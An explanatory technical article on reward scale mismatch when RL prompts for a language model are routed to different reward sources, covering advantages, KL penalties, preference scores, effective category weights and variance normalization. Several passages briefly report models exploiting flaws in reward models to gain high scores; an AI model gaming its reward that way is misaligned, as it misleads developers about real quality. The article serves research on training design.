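# Reward scale mismatch and normalization when prompts are routed to different reward sources

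## How several reward sources train one language model

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in building a large language model. The model can already hold a conversation by then, because it has learned to predict text from an enormous corpus and then to imitate example answers. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a *reward source*, meaning whatever does the grading, scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

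Few reward sources suit every request. A program can check the answer to an algebra problem against the known solution, but it cannot grade a wedding toast. Developers therefore sort their training prompts into *categories*, such as mathematics, open-ended requests and harmful requests, and give each category a suitable reward source. The scores from these sources have no common unit, and mixing them in one training run causes a problem called reward scale mismatch. Normalization is the arithmetic developers apply to the scores to correct it.

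A model trained on one category alone gets worse at the others, so developers have a reason to mix categories. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a run over 21 training environments, including mathematics, code, safety and chat. Training on all of them at once gave stable gains, while training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks.

### One training step

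A step begins with a batch of prompts. The model samples one or more responses to each prompt, and the responses to one prompt form a *group*. For scale, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports groups of 16 and a batch size of 8,192. The reward source then gives each response y to a prompt x a number, r(x, y), and the algorithm subtracts a baseline b, which estimates what the model scores on that prompt on average:

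A = r(x, y) − b

The result A is the *advantage*: how much better than the baseline the response scored. The algorithm next changes the model's parameters θ in the direction

A × ∇ log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the response. The gradient, ∇ log π, points towards parameter values that make this response more probable. The advantage multiplies it. A positive advantage therefore makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of 2 pushes twenty times as hard as an advantage of 0.1 if the gradients are alike.

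*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, explains the reason for the baseline. Subtracting a number that depends only on the prompt makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value. Suppose four responses to one prompt score 3, 4, 4 and 5. With their mean as the baseline, the advantages are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Adding 100 to every score would leave these advantages unchanged, but multiplying every score by 10 would make them ten times as large. The baseline therefore removes the level of the scores but not their *spread*, meaning the standard deviation of a source's scores over several responses to the same prompt.

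Most work on this subject uses one of two algorithms, which differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the score and uses its prediction at each token as the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the group's mean score instead, so it needs no second network. In its original form, it also divides each score's difference from that mean by the group's standard deviation. Both algorithms clip the update, so once a response's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set fraction since sampling, pushing it further in the same direction has no effect.

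Clipping limits a single step. A different device, the *KL penalty*, limits how far the model drifts over the whole run. The algorithm keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the copy's, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. What training maximizes is then

average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

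so the strength β fixes how many points of score justify a given amount of drift. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the score itself, while GRPO puts it in the loss as a separate term. The penalty guards against a model that learns to exploit flaws in its reward source. It has become less common: Lambert notes that many developers switched it off as they moved from preference scores to answers that a program can check. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, removed it and found that training neither became unstable nor over-optimized the rewards.

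### What the reward sources return

A *preference reward model* is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and a response. It learns from pairs. Human labellers, or another model standing in for them, read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training fits the scores to those choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

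The difference r_A − r_B is the *margin*. A margin of 0 corresponds to an even chance, 1 to about 73%, and 2 to about 88%. The formula sets no upper or lower limit on the scores. Adding the same constant to all of them changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 4 has meaning only through its difference from another score.

A *safety classifier* usually learns from single responses. For the safety reward in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe", whereas its helpfulness model learned from preference pairs. A classifier typically applies a sigmoid to its raw output to produce a probability between 0 and 1, but some newer classifiers generate a label. The one in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) chooses among "Safe", "Controversial" and "Unsafe". When its developers used it as the sole reward, only "Safe" counted as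 success, so a "Controversial" response earned no more than an "Unsafe" one.

*Checking programs* mostly return 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mathematics checker in *Olmo 3* uses computer algebra to compare the model's answer with a reference answer, then returns 1 or 0. For code, the developers tried one rule that gives the share of test cases the program passed and another that gives 1 only if it passed them all. A program that passes nine of ten tests earns 0.9 under the first rule and 0 under the second. The choice of rule therefore changes the spread of scores even when the prompts, responses and tests stay the same.

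The last kind is the *rubric judge*, a language model that grades a response against written criteria. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, defines a rubric as a list of weighted criteria for a single prompt. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is a typical case. Its judge awards 0 to 4 points on each criterion, a formula rescales the points to between 0 and 1, and the reward is the average of the rescaled scores, weighted by importance. Judges can also work without a rubric; for open-ended chat, *Olmo 3* asks one for a quality score between 0 and 1. Such judges have replaced preference reward models in some systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models, and for tasks that are hard to check, the model being trained grades responses against rubrics itself.

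### Routing and summing

*Routing* means choosing the reward source, or set of sources, by the category of the prompt. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes the current large-scale form, in which one joint stage of reinforcement learning sends each environment's samples to the matching checking program or reward model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, each general query belongs to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset and receives that dataset's reward.

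*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model agent to pick a suitable tool for each query from a library of reward tools. If none fits, the agent downloads a suitable reward model from a public repository or writes a checking program, and adds the new tool to the library. The paper compares this with a hand-designed scheme that routes by task. That scheme uses a 0-or-1 check for mathematics and for code, a preference reward model for dialogue, and an equally weighted sum of a word-overlap measure and a translation reward model for translation.

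The results show why developers route prompts to different reward sources, but also that routing alone does not guarantee improvement. When the dialogue reward model scored every task, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 32% to zero. The model had learned to format its answers for a different mathematics dataset, and the reward model did not penalize this. The hand-designed routing raised accuracy to 95%. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the same routing lowered GSM8K accuracy from 60.5% to 42.4% and the average over all benchmarks from 37.8 to 33.6. The agent's routing improved the averages of both models. The comparison changed which source scored each task but did not separately vary the scale of the scores, so it does not show whether scale contributed to the Llama result.

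*Summing* differs from routing because several reward sources score the same response. The algorithm adds their scores, usually with a weight on each. *DEEPRUBRIC* adds its rubric reward to smaller rewards for correct format, good citations and sufficient use of search.

Under pure routing, a single source scores all the responses to a given prompt, so changing its units cannot change their ranking. The mismatch makes one category's prompts influence training more than another's. When rewards are summed, the mismatch lies within each response's score and can reverse a ranking. For example, two answers to a delicate medical question might be scored by adding a safety probability and a helpfulness score at equal weight. The careful answer gets 0.95 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, for a total of 3.95. The reckless one gets 0.15 and 4, for a total of 4.15, and ranks higher. The safety gap of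 0.80 is close to the largest a probability allows, but the one-point helpfulness gap outweighs it.

Many systems combine several reward terms on each response and also vary those terms by prompt type. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) does this. A safe answer earns 1.5 on harmful prompts but 0.5 on prompts that merely sound sensitive. On the latter, a separate term gives 1.0 for complying, to counter *over-refusal*, the habit of refusing harmless requests. The designers chose these values by category, so the differences in scale reflect their priorities.

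Distillation can keep scores from different reward sources separate. *DeepSeek-V4* uses it to replace its predecessor's mixed reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek first trains a specialist model for each domain with that domain's own rewards, then trains a single student to match the output probabilities of more than ten specialists on text that the student generates. No update combines scores from mathematics and chat, although someone still has to set a weight for each specialist. Distillation has not displaced routing. NVIDIA also distils from specialists, but only after a joint stage in which scores from every environment train the same model.

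### An example with three categories

A small invented training run makes the effects of scale easier to follow. It uses pure routing, with one reward source for each category.

| Category | Share of prompts | Reward source | Mean score | Score spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 30% | Safety classifier (probability that the response is safe) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Open-ended requests | 50% | Preference reward model | 4 | 2 |
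| Mathematics | 20% | Checking program | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The checker gives partial credit on problems with several parts. If it marked every answer 0 or 1, a prompt with a mean of 0.5 would have a spread of exactly 0.5. All the prompts in a category share its mean and spread, so the category's mean is also each prompt's baseline.

A response that scores one spread above its category's mean gets a different advantage in each category. The classifier gives the refusal of a harmful request 1.0, which is an advantage of 0.1. The mathematics solution scores 0.9, an advantage of 0.4. The reward model gives the open-ended answer 6, an advantage of 2. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer that answer to an average one about 88% of the time.

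In practice, prompts in the same category can contribute unequally to the update. If the model always or never solves a mathematics problem, the rewards for that problem's group of responses have zero spread, and with the group mean as the baseline they contribute nothing. *Olmo 3* discards such groups and samples new prompts to fill the batch, so the mix of prompts that trains the model can differ from the mix its developers put in.

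## Why scores from different reward sources are not comparable

In the example with three categories, a response one spread above average gained 0.1 points from the safety classifier and 2 points from the preference reward model. These gains are on different scales, so the open-ended answer is not necessarily a twenty times bigger improvement than the refusal. "Different scales" can mean four things.

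### Four kinds of mismatch

Reward sources can differ in where they place zero. One reward model might score three responses 3, 4 and 5 while another scores the same three −7, −6 and −5. The gaps between scores are the same, so subtracting a baseline for each prompt removes the difference. But a rule such as "keep every response with a raw score above 0" would keep all three responses under the first model and none under the second.

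Reward sources can also use different units. One classifier might report 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 where another reports percentages of 40, 50 and 60, and the gaps in the second set are still a hundred times as large after subtracting a baseline. Even scores with the same range can have different units. *SCORE* (Jung, Kim et al., 2025) combines two rewards for generated audio: a text-match score that runs from 0 to 1 and a quality score that runs from 0 to 10 but mostly falls between 5 and 7. Dividing quality by ten gives both a range of 0 to 1, but most clips then differ in quality by no more than 0.2.

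A linear formula can align zero points and units, as it does for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it cannot change the shape of a distribution. Each row below shows five responses to one prompt.

| Shape | Raw scores | After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | −1.4, −0.7, 0, 0.7, 1.4 |
| Binary, with success rare | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 2 |
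| Clumped at the top | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | −2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Long upper tail | 1, 2, 3, 4, 20 | −0.7, −0.6, −0.4, −0.3, 2 |

After normalization, all four rows have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but they would train a model differently. In the binary row, the strongest push is towards the one success, and in the clumped row it is away from the one poor answer. In the long-tailed row, a single outlier shrinks the one-point gaps between the other responses to 0.14, while the same gaps in the evenly spread row become 0.7.

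The remaining kind of mismatch occurs within one source, when its zero point or unit shifts from prompt to prompt. A reward model might score three limericks 5, 6 and 7 and three answers to a tax question −1, 0 and 1, although people would find the two sets equally good. It might also give 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 to three explanations of photosynthesis that differ in quality as much as the limericks do, so a point would represent ten times as much quality on that prompt as on the limerick prompt. Statistics for a whole category cannot correct this, because the zero point and unit can differ among the prompts in the category.

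Sources also differ in accuracy and importance, which are easy to confuse with scale. *Accuracy* is how often a source ranks the better response higher. Multiplying every score by 10 leaves accuracy unchanged, so rescaling cannot fix a source that ranks responses wrongly. *Importance* is how much the designers decide a category or reward should count, which they express as a *declared weight*. One example is the decision, described above, to give safe answers higher rewards on harmful prompts than on prompts that merely sound sensitive. Normalizing those two sets of rewards separately afterwards would erase the intended difference.

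### What preference data leave undetermined

For each labelled pair of responses to a prompt, the training of a preference reward model lowers the loss

−log sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where y₁ is the response that people preferred. The constant that one can add to the scores without effect may even differ from prompt to prompt, because any c(x) that depends only on the prompt enters both terms and cancels. The limericks could score 105, 106 and 107 and fit the data equally well, and more pairs of this kind would not settle the matter. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) draws a practical consequence: the paper argues that such scores give no trustworthy threshold between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

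The trained network still has to produce some constant for each prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. They found a larger share for reward models than for human ratings. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human helpfulness ratings, the share was 34% to 64% for the models and near zero for the human ratings. On the older HelpSteer, it was 45% to 65% for the models and 26% for the human ratings.

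However, these shifts carry some information. The same study pooled the HelpSteer responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% with the highest scores. It then repeated the selection after reducing each score by the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This subtraction cannot change any ranking within a prompt, yet the average human rating of the selected responses fell for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was at least about as large for the three models trained on preference pairs as for the three trained on ratings. The constants in the preference-trained models evidently held some information about which prompts had received good answers, even though the training loss did not require it.

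Determining the constants requires other data. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match each prompt's average human rating as well as the differences within it, selection across prompts improved. Accuracy within prompts was slightly lower, at 75.3% against 76.1% for the larger of their two model sizes. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would also help, since each one relates two constants. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in the usual practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt.

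### Where the unit comes from

Preference data do fix a unit, but it depends on how consistently people label. If 95% of labellers prefer response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry formula fits only when the margin is log(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9. If 65% prefer A, the margin is about 0.6. In one derivation that Sun and colleagues give, each response's quality varies randomly around a true value u, with noise of scale b, and the probability of preferring A is

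sigmoid((u_A − u_B) / b)

The choices determine only the ratio of the true quality gap to b, so the reward model's scores are already divided by b. A true quality gap of 2 gives a score margin of 2 when b is 1 and 0.5 when b is 4.

There is better evidence that reward margins widen when labellers agree than that safety reward models give wider margins than helpfulness models. The second claim assumes that labellers agree more readily that a refusal beats bomb-making instructions than on which of two holiday plans is better.

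Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained Bradley–Terry models on two versions of the same human data, one with only the majority's choice for each pair and the other with every labeller's choice. On pairs where the labellers agreed, training on every labeller's choice lowered the average probability that the model gave to its preferred response. It fell from 79% to 67% on the MultiPref dataset (margins of roughly 1.3 and 0.7) and from 75% to 72% on HelpSteer2 (roughly 1.1 and 0.9). The drop was larger on MultiPref, where labellers also diverged more often (on 39% of pairs, against 24%). Inconsistent labels thus seem to shrink a model's margins throughout, even on pairs where labellers agree.

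The link is much weaker for individual pairs, so a wide margin is poor evidence that people would agree about a particular pair. The same researchers found that reward models gave contested and agreed pairs similar margins, even after training on every label. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings separated agreed pairs by 1.57 points on average and contested pairs by 1.22.

Safety labels are not reliably more consistent than helpfulness labels. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. If every pair were equally hard, those rates would imply margins of about 1.4 for helpfulness and 1.3 for safety. The difference is small, and it runs opposite to the prediction that safety margins are wider. Zhang and colleagues also found that labellers often disagree about refusals, including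 which of two refusals is better. Obviously dangerous requests may still produce wide margins, but a safety dataset also contains borderline requests.

Training choices also change the unit of the scores. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models and used a larger margin term in the loss for pairs of clearly distinct responses. Subtracting a margin m from the score difference inside the sigmoid raises the fitted difference by m. The length of training can also matter. When labellers always agree on some type of pair, the loss keeps falling as the score difference grows, so the difference grows until training ends or a penalty on large scores stops it.

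### Measured score distributions

In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) scored the HH-RLHF preference dataset with five reward models built on different base models.

| Base model | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | −14.7 | −0.03 | 15.6 | 4.5 | 78.9% |
| Baichuan2, 13B | −13.1 | 2.0 | 10.6 | 2.7 | 86.8% |
| Baichuan2, 33B | −7.1 | 0.6 | 7.1 | 2.6 | 91.7% |
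| Qwen2, 72B | −10.1 | −1.0 | 16.6 | 3.1 | 93.4% |
| Baichuan2, 177B | −6.7 | 6.7 | 14.2 | 2.8 | 95.0% |

A score of 3 is above average for four of these models and more than one standard deviation below average for the largest. The least accurate model has the widest distribution, about 1.7 times as wide as the narrowest, so adding up the five raw scores would probably give it the most influence. The largest Baichuan2 model's lowest score is 4.7 standard deviations below its mean and its highest is 2.6 above, while Qwen2's scores extend further above its mean than below it. Each extreme is a single response's score, so the extremes are weaker evidence than the means and standard deviations.

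These deviations cover the whole dataset, so they include shifts between prompts, unlike the score spread defined earlier, which covers responses to one prompt. The researchers proposed normalizing each model's scores with its statistics on this dataset, which a later section discusses, but they did not test this in a full training run.

Scores from one source can also mean different things for different types of task. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a ByteDance system whose reward model compares each response with a reference and returns a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is supposed to mean that the two are equally good. The reference is a known correct answer for reasoning tasks and the best of several sampled responses for other tasks, so a score of 0.5 represents different levels of quality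 in the two cases.

About 90% of the system's newly collected prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that many of the high-scoring ones exploited flaws in the reward model and were worse than their references, so the nominal midpoint of 0.5 had little meaning in practice. The team wanted to train on the lowest-scoring prompts, but score distributions differed between task domains, and a single cutoff would have favoured the domains with lower scores. It therefore normalized the scores within each domain before choosing prompts.

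Another problem is that language-model judges' ratings bunch together. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate 2,284 of its own responses from 0 to 5, and it gave 79% of them a 5. At that rate, two responses picked at random would both get a 5 about 62% of the time. A model may be unusually generous when rating its own work. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges instead kept to the middle of the scale.

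Rescaling ratings to a common range does not make them comparable, because the requested scale affects the rating itself. Kim and colleagues had a judge rate the same responses by the same criteria on different scales. Its most common rating was 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, which converts to 100 out of 100, but 7.0 on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, which converts to 80. Across twelve alternative scales, an average of 20% of ratings on tasks that call for judgement moved by more than 10 points out of 100, compared with 12% on tasks with checkable answers.

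Telling the judge to give excellent responses the maximum score helped more with mathematics problems than with a set of challenging open-ended prompts. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of ratings that moved by more than 10 points fell from 65% to 3% for the mathematics problems, but only from 97% to 72% for the open-ended prompts. Developers are most likely to need a judge for open-ended prompts.

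### Does equal variance mean equal say?

If scores have no natural common unit, an obvious remedy is to rescale every source to the same variance (the square of the standard deviation). The usual justification is that this gives each source equal influence. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, examines this idea for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true and must weigh several theories that measure value in unrelated units. The method multiplies each theory's valuation of an option by the probability the person assigns to that theory, then adds the results. A weighted sum of rewards has the same form, with responses as the options and declared weights in place of probabilities.

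The argument begins with a theory that values all options equally. Such a theory has no influence on the choice, so the philosophers measure any other theory's say by its distance from the nearest flat one. If a theory gives n options the values v₁ to vₙ, with mean m, the ordinary straight-line distance is

√((v₁ − m)² + … + (vₙ − m)²)

which is √n times the standard deviation. Theories with equal variance are therefore equally far from having no say.

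A second argument is that equal variance gives every theory the same voting power. If the person becomes very slightly more confident in one theory, the chosen option becomes slightly better on average by that theory's standard, and this gain is the same for every theory.

Both arguments depend on premises that one could reject. The distance argument leads to equal average deviations from the median if one adds up absolute differences instead of squares, and to equal ranges if one counts only the largest difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice, but they have a good case against equalizing ranges, which gives too much influence to a theory that sorts options into just two classes. A checker that passes half of all answers has a standard deviation equal to 50% of its range, compared with 15% for the Llama 3 reward model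 in the table above. If their ranges were equalized, the checker's scores would have more than three times the standard deviation of the reward model's. The voting argument leads to equal average differences between pairs of options if one counts only how often a theory changes the decision, not how much it gains.

Variance normalization also rests on a premise about which responses to include when computing the variance, and that choice can change which one wins. Suppose response A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, while B scores 1 and 0.9. If the variances are equalized over these two responses, and safety has a weight of 1.2 and helpfulness a weight of 1, B wins. Suppose the variances are then equalized over A, B and a third response, C, which scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. C comes last, but its low safety score raises the variance in safety, which shrinks the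 normalized safety gap between A and B enough that A wins. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which applies variance normalization to agents that learn by trial and error, reports a similar case.

According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by a collaborator of the three philosophers, every normalization has this problem unless it lets one theory dictate the outcome or sometimes picks an option that all the theories consider worse than another. The collaborator adds that the search for a principled method failed "in a certain sense", since no clear winner emerged.

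A different objection is that equal influence may not be desirable. More may be at stake under some theories than others, and unequal influence can't be unfair to a theory the way it can to a person. If a choice is minor according to a theory, an accurate representation of that theory should keep it minor. The same objection applies to training. For example, one category of prompts might ask for email subject lines, where every draft is acceptable, and another might ask about drug doses, where the drafts range from safe to lethal. Scores in a true common unit would vary much less for the subject lines. Equalizing the variances would make the choice between two decent subject lines count as much as the choice between a safe dose and a lethal one.

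Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say reveals anything about how they truly compare. They defend it when no common unit exists or when an extreme theory would otherwise decide everything. For example, if a theory treats a lie as worse than almost any number of deaths, then without normalization, a one-in-a-million chance that it is true would be enough to rule out nearly every lie. Similarly, a reward source with scores in the thousands could outweigh the others even if its declared weight is tiny.

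This defence suits reward sources fairly well, since their units usually come from labelling noise or a judge's habits and reflect little about the stakes. Equal variance is therefore a reasonable default when designers have no better information. If they know that doses matter more than subject lines, they have to express that in the declared weights. Under pure routing the analogy is also weaker, because the sources never score the same response and compete only through their influence on the model's parameters.

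The philosophers' distinction between "narrow" and "broad" normalization answers part of the objection. Narrow normalization equalizes variance within each decision, so every decision has the same stakes for every theory. Broad normalization equalizes variance across all the decisions a person might face, so a theory can still treat some as more serious than others. The philosophers prefer broad normalization, partly because the narrow kind can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. In training, dividing by the standard deviation of one prompt's responses is narrow, and dividing by a figure for the whole category is broad. Broad normalization still allows a dangerous dosage question to count for more than a harmless one, but the dosage category as a whole has no more influence than the subject-line category.

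## How score scale sets each category's weight in training

Under pure routing, we can calculate each category's influence on the model's parameters using the simplest kind of advantage, which is a score minus the average score for its prompt.

### Share times spread

An update is the average of A × ∇ log π over all the responses in the batch. Suppose a category makes up a share p of the prompts, and each of its prompts has a score spread of s. A response's advantage is then s × z, where z is the number of spreads by which the response beat its prompt's average. Since s is the same throughout the category, it moves outside the average, and

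update = sum over categories of p × s × g

Here g is the category's average of z × ∇ log π, the update the category would produce if its scores had a spread of 1. Converting the scores to another unit changes s but not z or g.

If g is about equally long in every category, a category's *effective weight*, meaning the share of the update it in fact receives, is its p × s divided by the total for all categories. For the example with three categories, this gives:

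| Category | Share of prompts | Score spread | Share × spread | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 2.7% |
| Open-ended requests | 50% | 2 | 1.0 | 90.1% |
| Mathematics | 20% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 7.2% |

Harmful requests make up 30% of the prompts but get 2.7% of the weight. If the classifier reported the same judgements as percentages instead of probabilities, its spread would be 10, and harmful requests would get 73.5% of the weight.

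Developers could offset the differences in spread by changing the mix of prompts, but the mix would become very lopsided. Effective weights of 30%, 50% and 20% would require a batch of 80% harmful requests, 7% open-ended requests and 13% mathematics.

In real data, prompts in the same category have different spreads. Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) address this in *GoLongRL*, where they train a model to work with long documents, using nine tasks with nine scoring rules. They show that the squared length of a prompt's gradient is at most the average of A² times the squared length of ∇ log π. If the length of ∇ log π varies little, this limit depends mainly on the variance of the prompt's scores. They therefore average the variances of a task's prompts and use the square root as the task's spread.

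Pooling all of a task's scores would give the wrong standard deviation for judging its weight in training. If every answer to one mathematics problem scores 0 and every answer to another scores 1, the pooled standard deviation is 0.5, but neither problem contributes to the update.

Lv and colleagues also measured the average absolute advantage in each of their nine tasks. With only the mean subtracted, this average had a standard deviation across tasks equal to 54% of its mean. They argue that graded scores, such as a measure of overlap with a reference answer, vary more than 0-or-1 scores and so dominate training. This can be true in a particular dataset, for example if the model always or never solves most of the problems with 0-or-1 scores. It is not true in general, because scores between 0 and 1 with mean m have a variance of at most m(1 − m), and 0-or-1 scores always reach that maximum.

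Effective weights also change as the model learns. On a prompt where the model succeeds with probability q, rewards from a 0-or-1 source have a spread of √(q(1 − q)). This is 0.5 at a success rate of 50%, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%, so a category can lose four fifths of its weight as the model goes from half right to nearly always right. That loss is reasonable because little remains to learn, but the spread is also 0.1 at a success rate of 1%, where almost everything remains to learn. If a model complies with nearly every harmful request, the safety category gets little weight when the model most needs safety training. In the extreme case, a prompt has no spread at all, and *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) reports that the share of such prompts differs widely between tasks.

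### Why the learning rate and the optimizer do not correct the imbalance

The learning rate multiplies the whole update. Raising it twentyfold would give a refusal's advantage of 0.1 the same effect on the update that an open-ended answer's advantage of 2 had before, but it would also make the open-ended answer's effect twenty times larger.

Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, largely corrects for the overall scale of the scores but not for differences in scale between categories. For each parameter, it divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, so multiplying every score in the run by ten would barely change its steps. But Adam computes both averages from the combined gradient of the whole batch, so it divides every category's contribution to a parameter by the same number. It could restore a category's influence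 only over parameters that no other category affects, and in an ordinary dense network almost every prompt affects almost every parameter.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, make the same point about individual prompts. They prove that, for scores between −1 and 1,

length of a prompt's gradient ≤ 6 × L × γ × s^(2/3)

where L is the maximum length of a response and γ measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. A prompt with almost no spread therefore has almost no gradient, however poor its average score. A similar limit holds for PPO. The power of 2/3 appears because the theorem covers every possible pattern of scores in that range. For a mere change of units, the gradient changes in direct proportion to the spread.

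Their experiments used Adam, and the imbalance persisted. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, many prompts had low average scores and almost no spread in scores under the starting model. Reinforcement learning improved those prompts little, and raising the learning rate did not fix this. Training the model on example answers first helped, and reduced the number of prompts with a small spread. On some datasets, examples for 1% of the prompts were enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the score it reached with examples for all of them.

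### Score spread and learning speed

The spread of scores affects the speed of learning even when one source scores every prompt. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the time the average score needs to rise by a given amount. The bound is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of scores within prompts at the start of training, so cutting V to a thousandth raises this bound tenfold. The bound applies to increases in both the score used in training and the true quality of the responses.

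Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, so training with a perfectly accurate model can still be slow. To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with seven reward sources, one at a time. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward. Five others were trained on its preferences, with varying proportions of Pythia's own responses in their training data. The seventh source ranked responses exactly as the true reward did, but with smaller gaps between their scores.

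After one pass through the prompts, a source's score variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Its accuracy on Pythia's own responses correlated at −0.28 with the rise in the true reward. Training on the source that ranked responses perfectly but with small score gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate sources did.

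These correlations rest on only seven sources, and the researchers built one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation is not evidence that accuracy does harm. Accuracy also mattered more in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and could even fall.

Razin and colleagues put all seven sources on a common scale before training, so differences in units cannot explain the result. The remaining differences in variance came from how far apart each source scored Pythia's responses. The reward model trained only on Pythia's responses had a variance of 0.63, compared with 0.31 for the one trained only on an existing dataset. In a mixture of categories, a difference like this would give one category about 1.4 times the standard deviation of another, even with both reward models on the same scale.

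Developers can make up some of the lost speed by training for longer when there is a single reward source, but in a mixture, longer training also gives the dominant category more time to change the model.

### How scale changes the goal of training

With a KL penalty, scale also affects where training would end up if it ran for an unlimited time. For a single prompt, training maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

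where π_ref is the starting model and the sums run over all possible responses. The probabilities must add up to 1, which a standard method enforces by adding a constant λ to each derivative. At the maximum, every response then satisfies

r(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π gives the ideal model:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this proof. The formula is older than its use in language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory work in the 2000s.

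*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to compare two responses. If the starting model is equally likely to give either one, the ideal model favours the higher-scoring one by a factor of exp(Δr / β), where Δr is the difference in score. Multiplying a source's scores by k changes this factor to exp(kΔr / β), the same as dividing β by k for that source alone. A single β therefore restrains some categories much more than others.

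The table applies this to the three categories with β = 0.5. Each row compares two responses whose scores differ by one spread and that were equally likely before training.

| Category | Difference in score | Factor in favour of the better response | Its share of the pair's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.1 | 1.22 | 55% |
| Mathematics | 0.4 | 2.23 | 69% |
| Open-ended requests | 2 | 54.6 | 98% |

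This calculation does not include each category's share of the prompts. If a model could treat every prompt separately, adding harmful requests would bring it to 55% sooner but would not raise that figure. Setting a separate β for each category, in proportion to its spread, would equalize the factors, but the scores' contributions to each update would remain as unequal as before. Dividing each category's scores by its spread addresses both the unequal factors and the unequal contributions.

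How much the KL argument matters depends on β, and 0.5 is a high value. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* gives 0.05 as the setting in open-instruct, a public training codebase. With β = 0.05, the better response to a harmful request would get 88% of the pair's probability, and the better response in the other two categories would get more than 99.9%. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a score difference of 0.1 multiplies the better response's odds by more than 10^43. The ideal model would then almost always give the top-scoring response in every category, and the differences in scale would hardly affect the goal of training.

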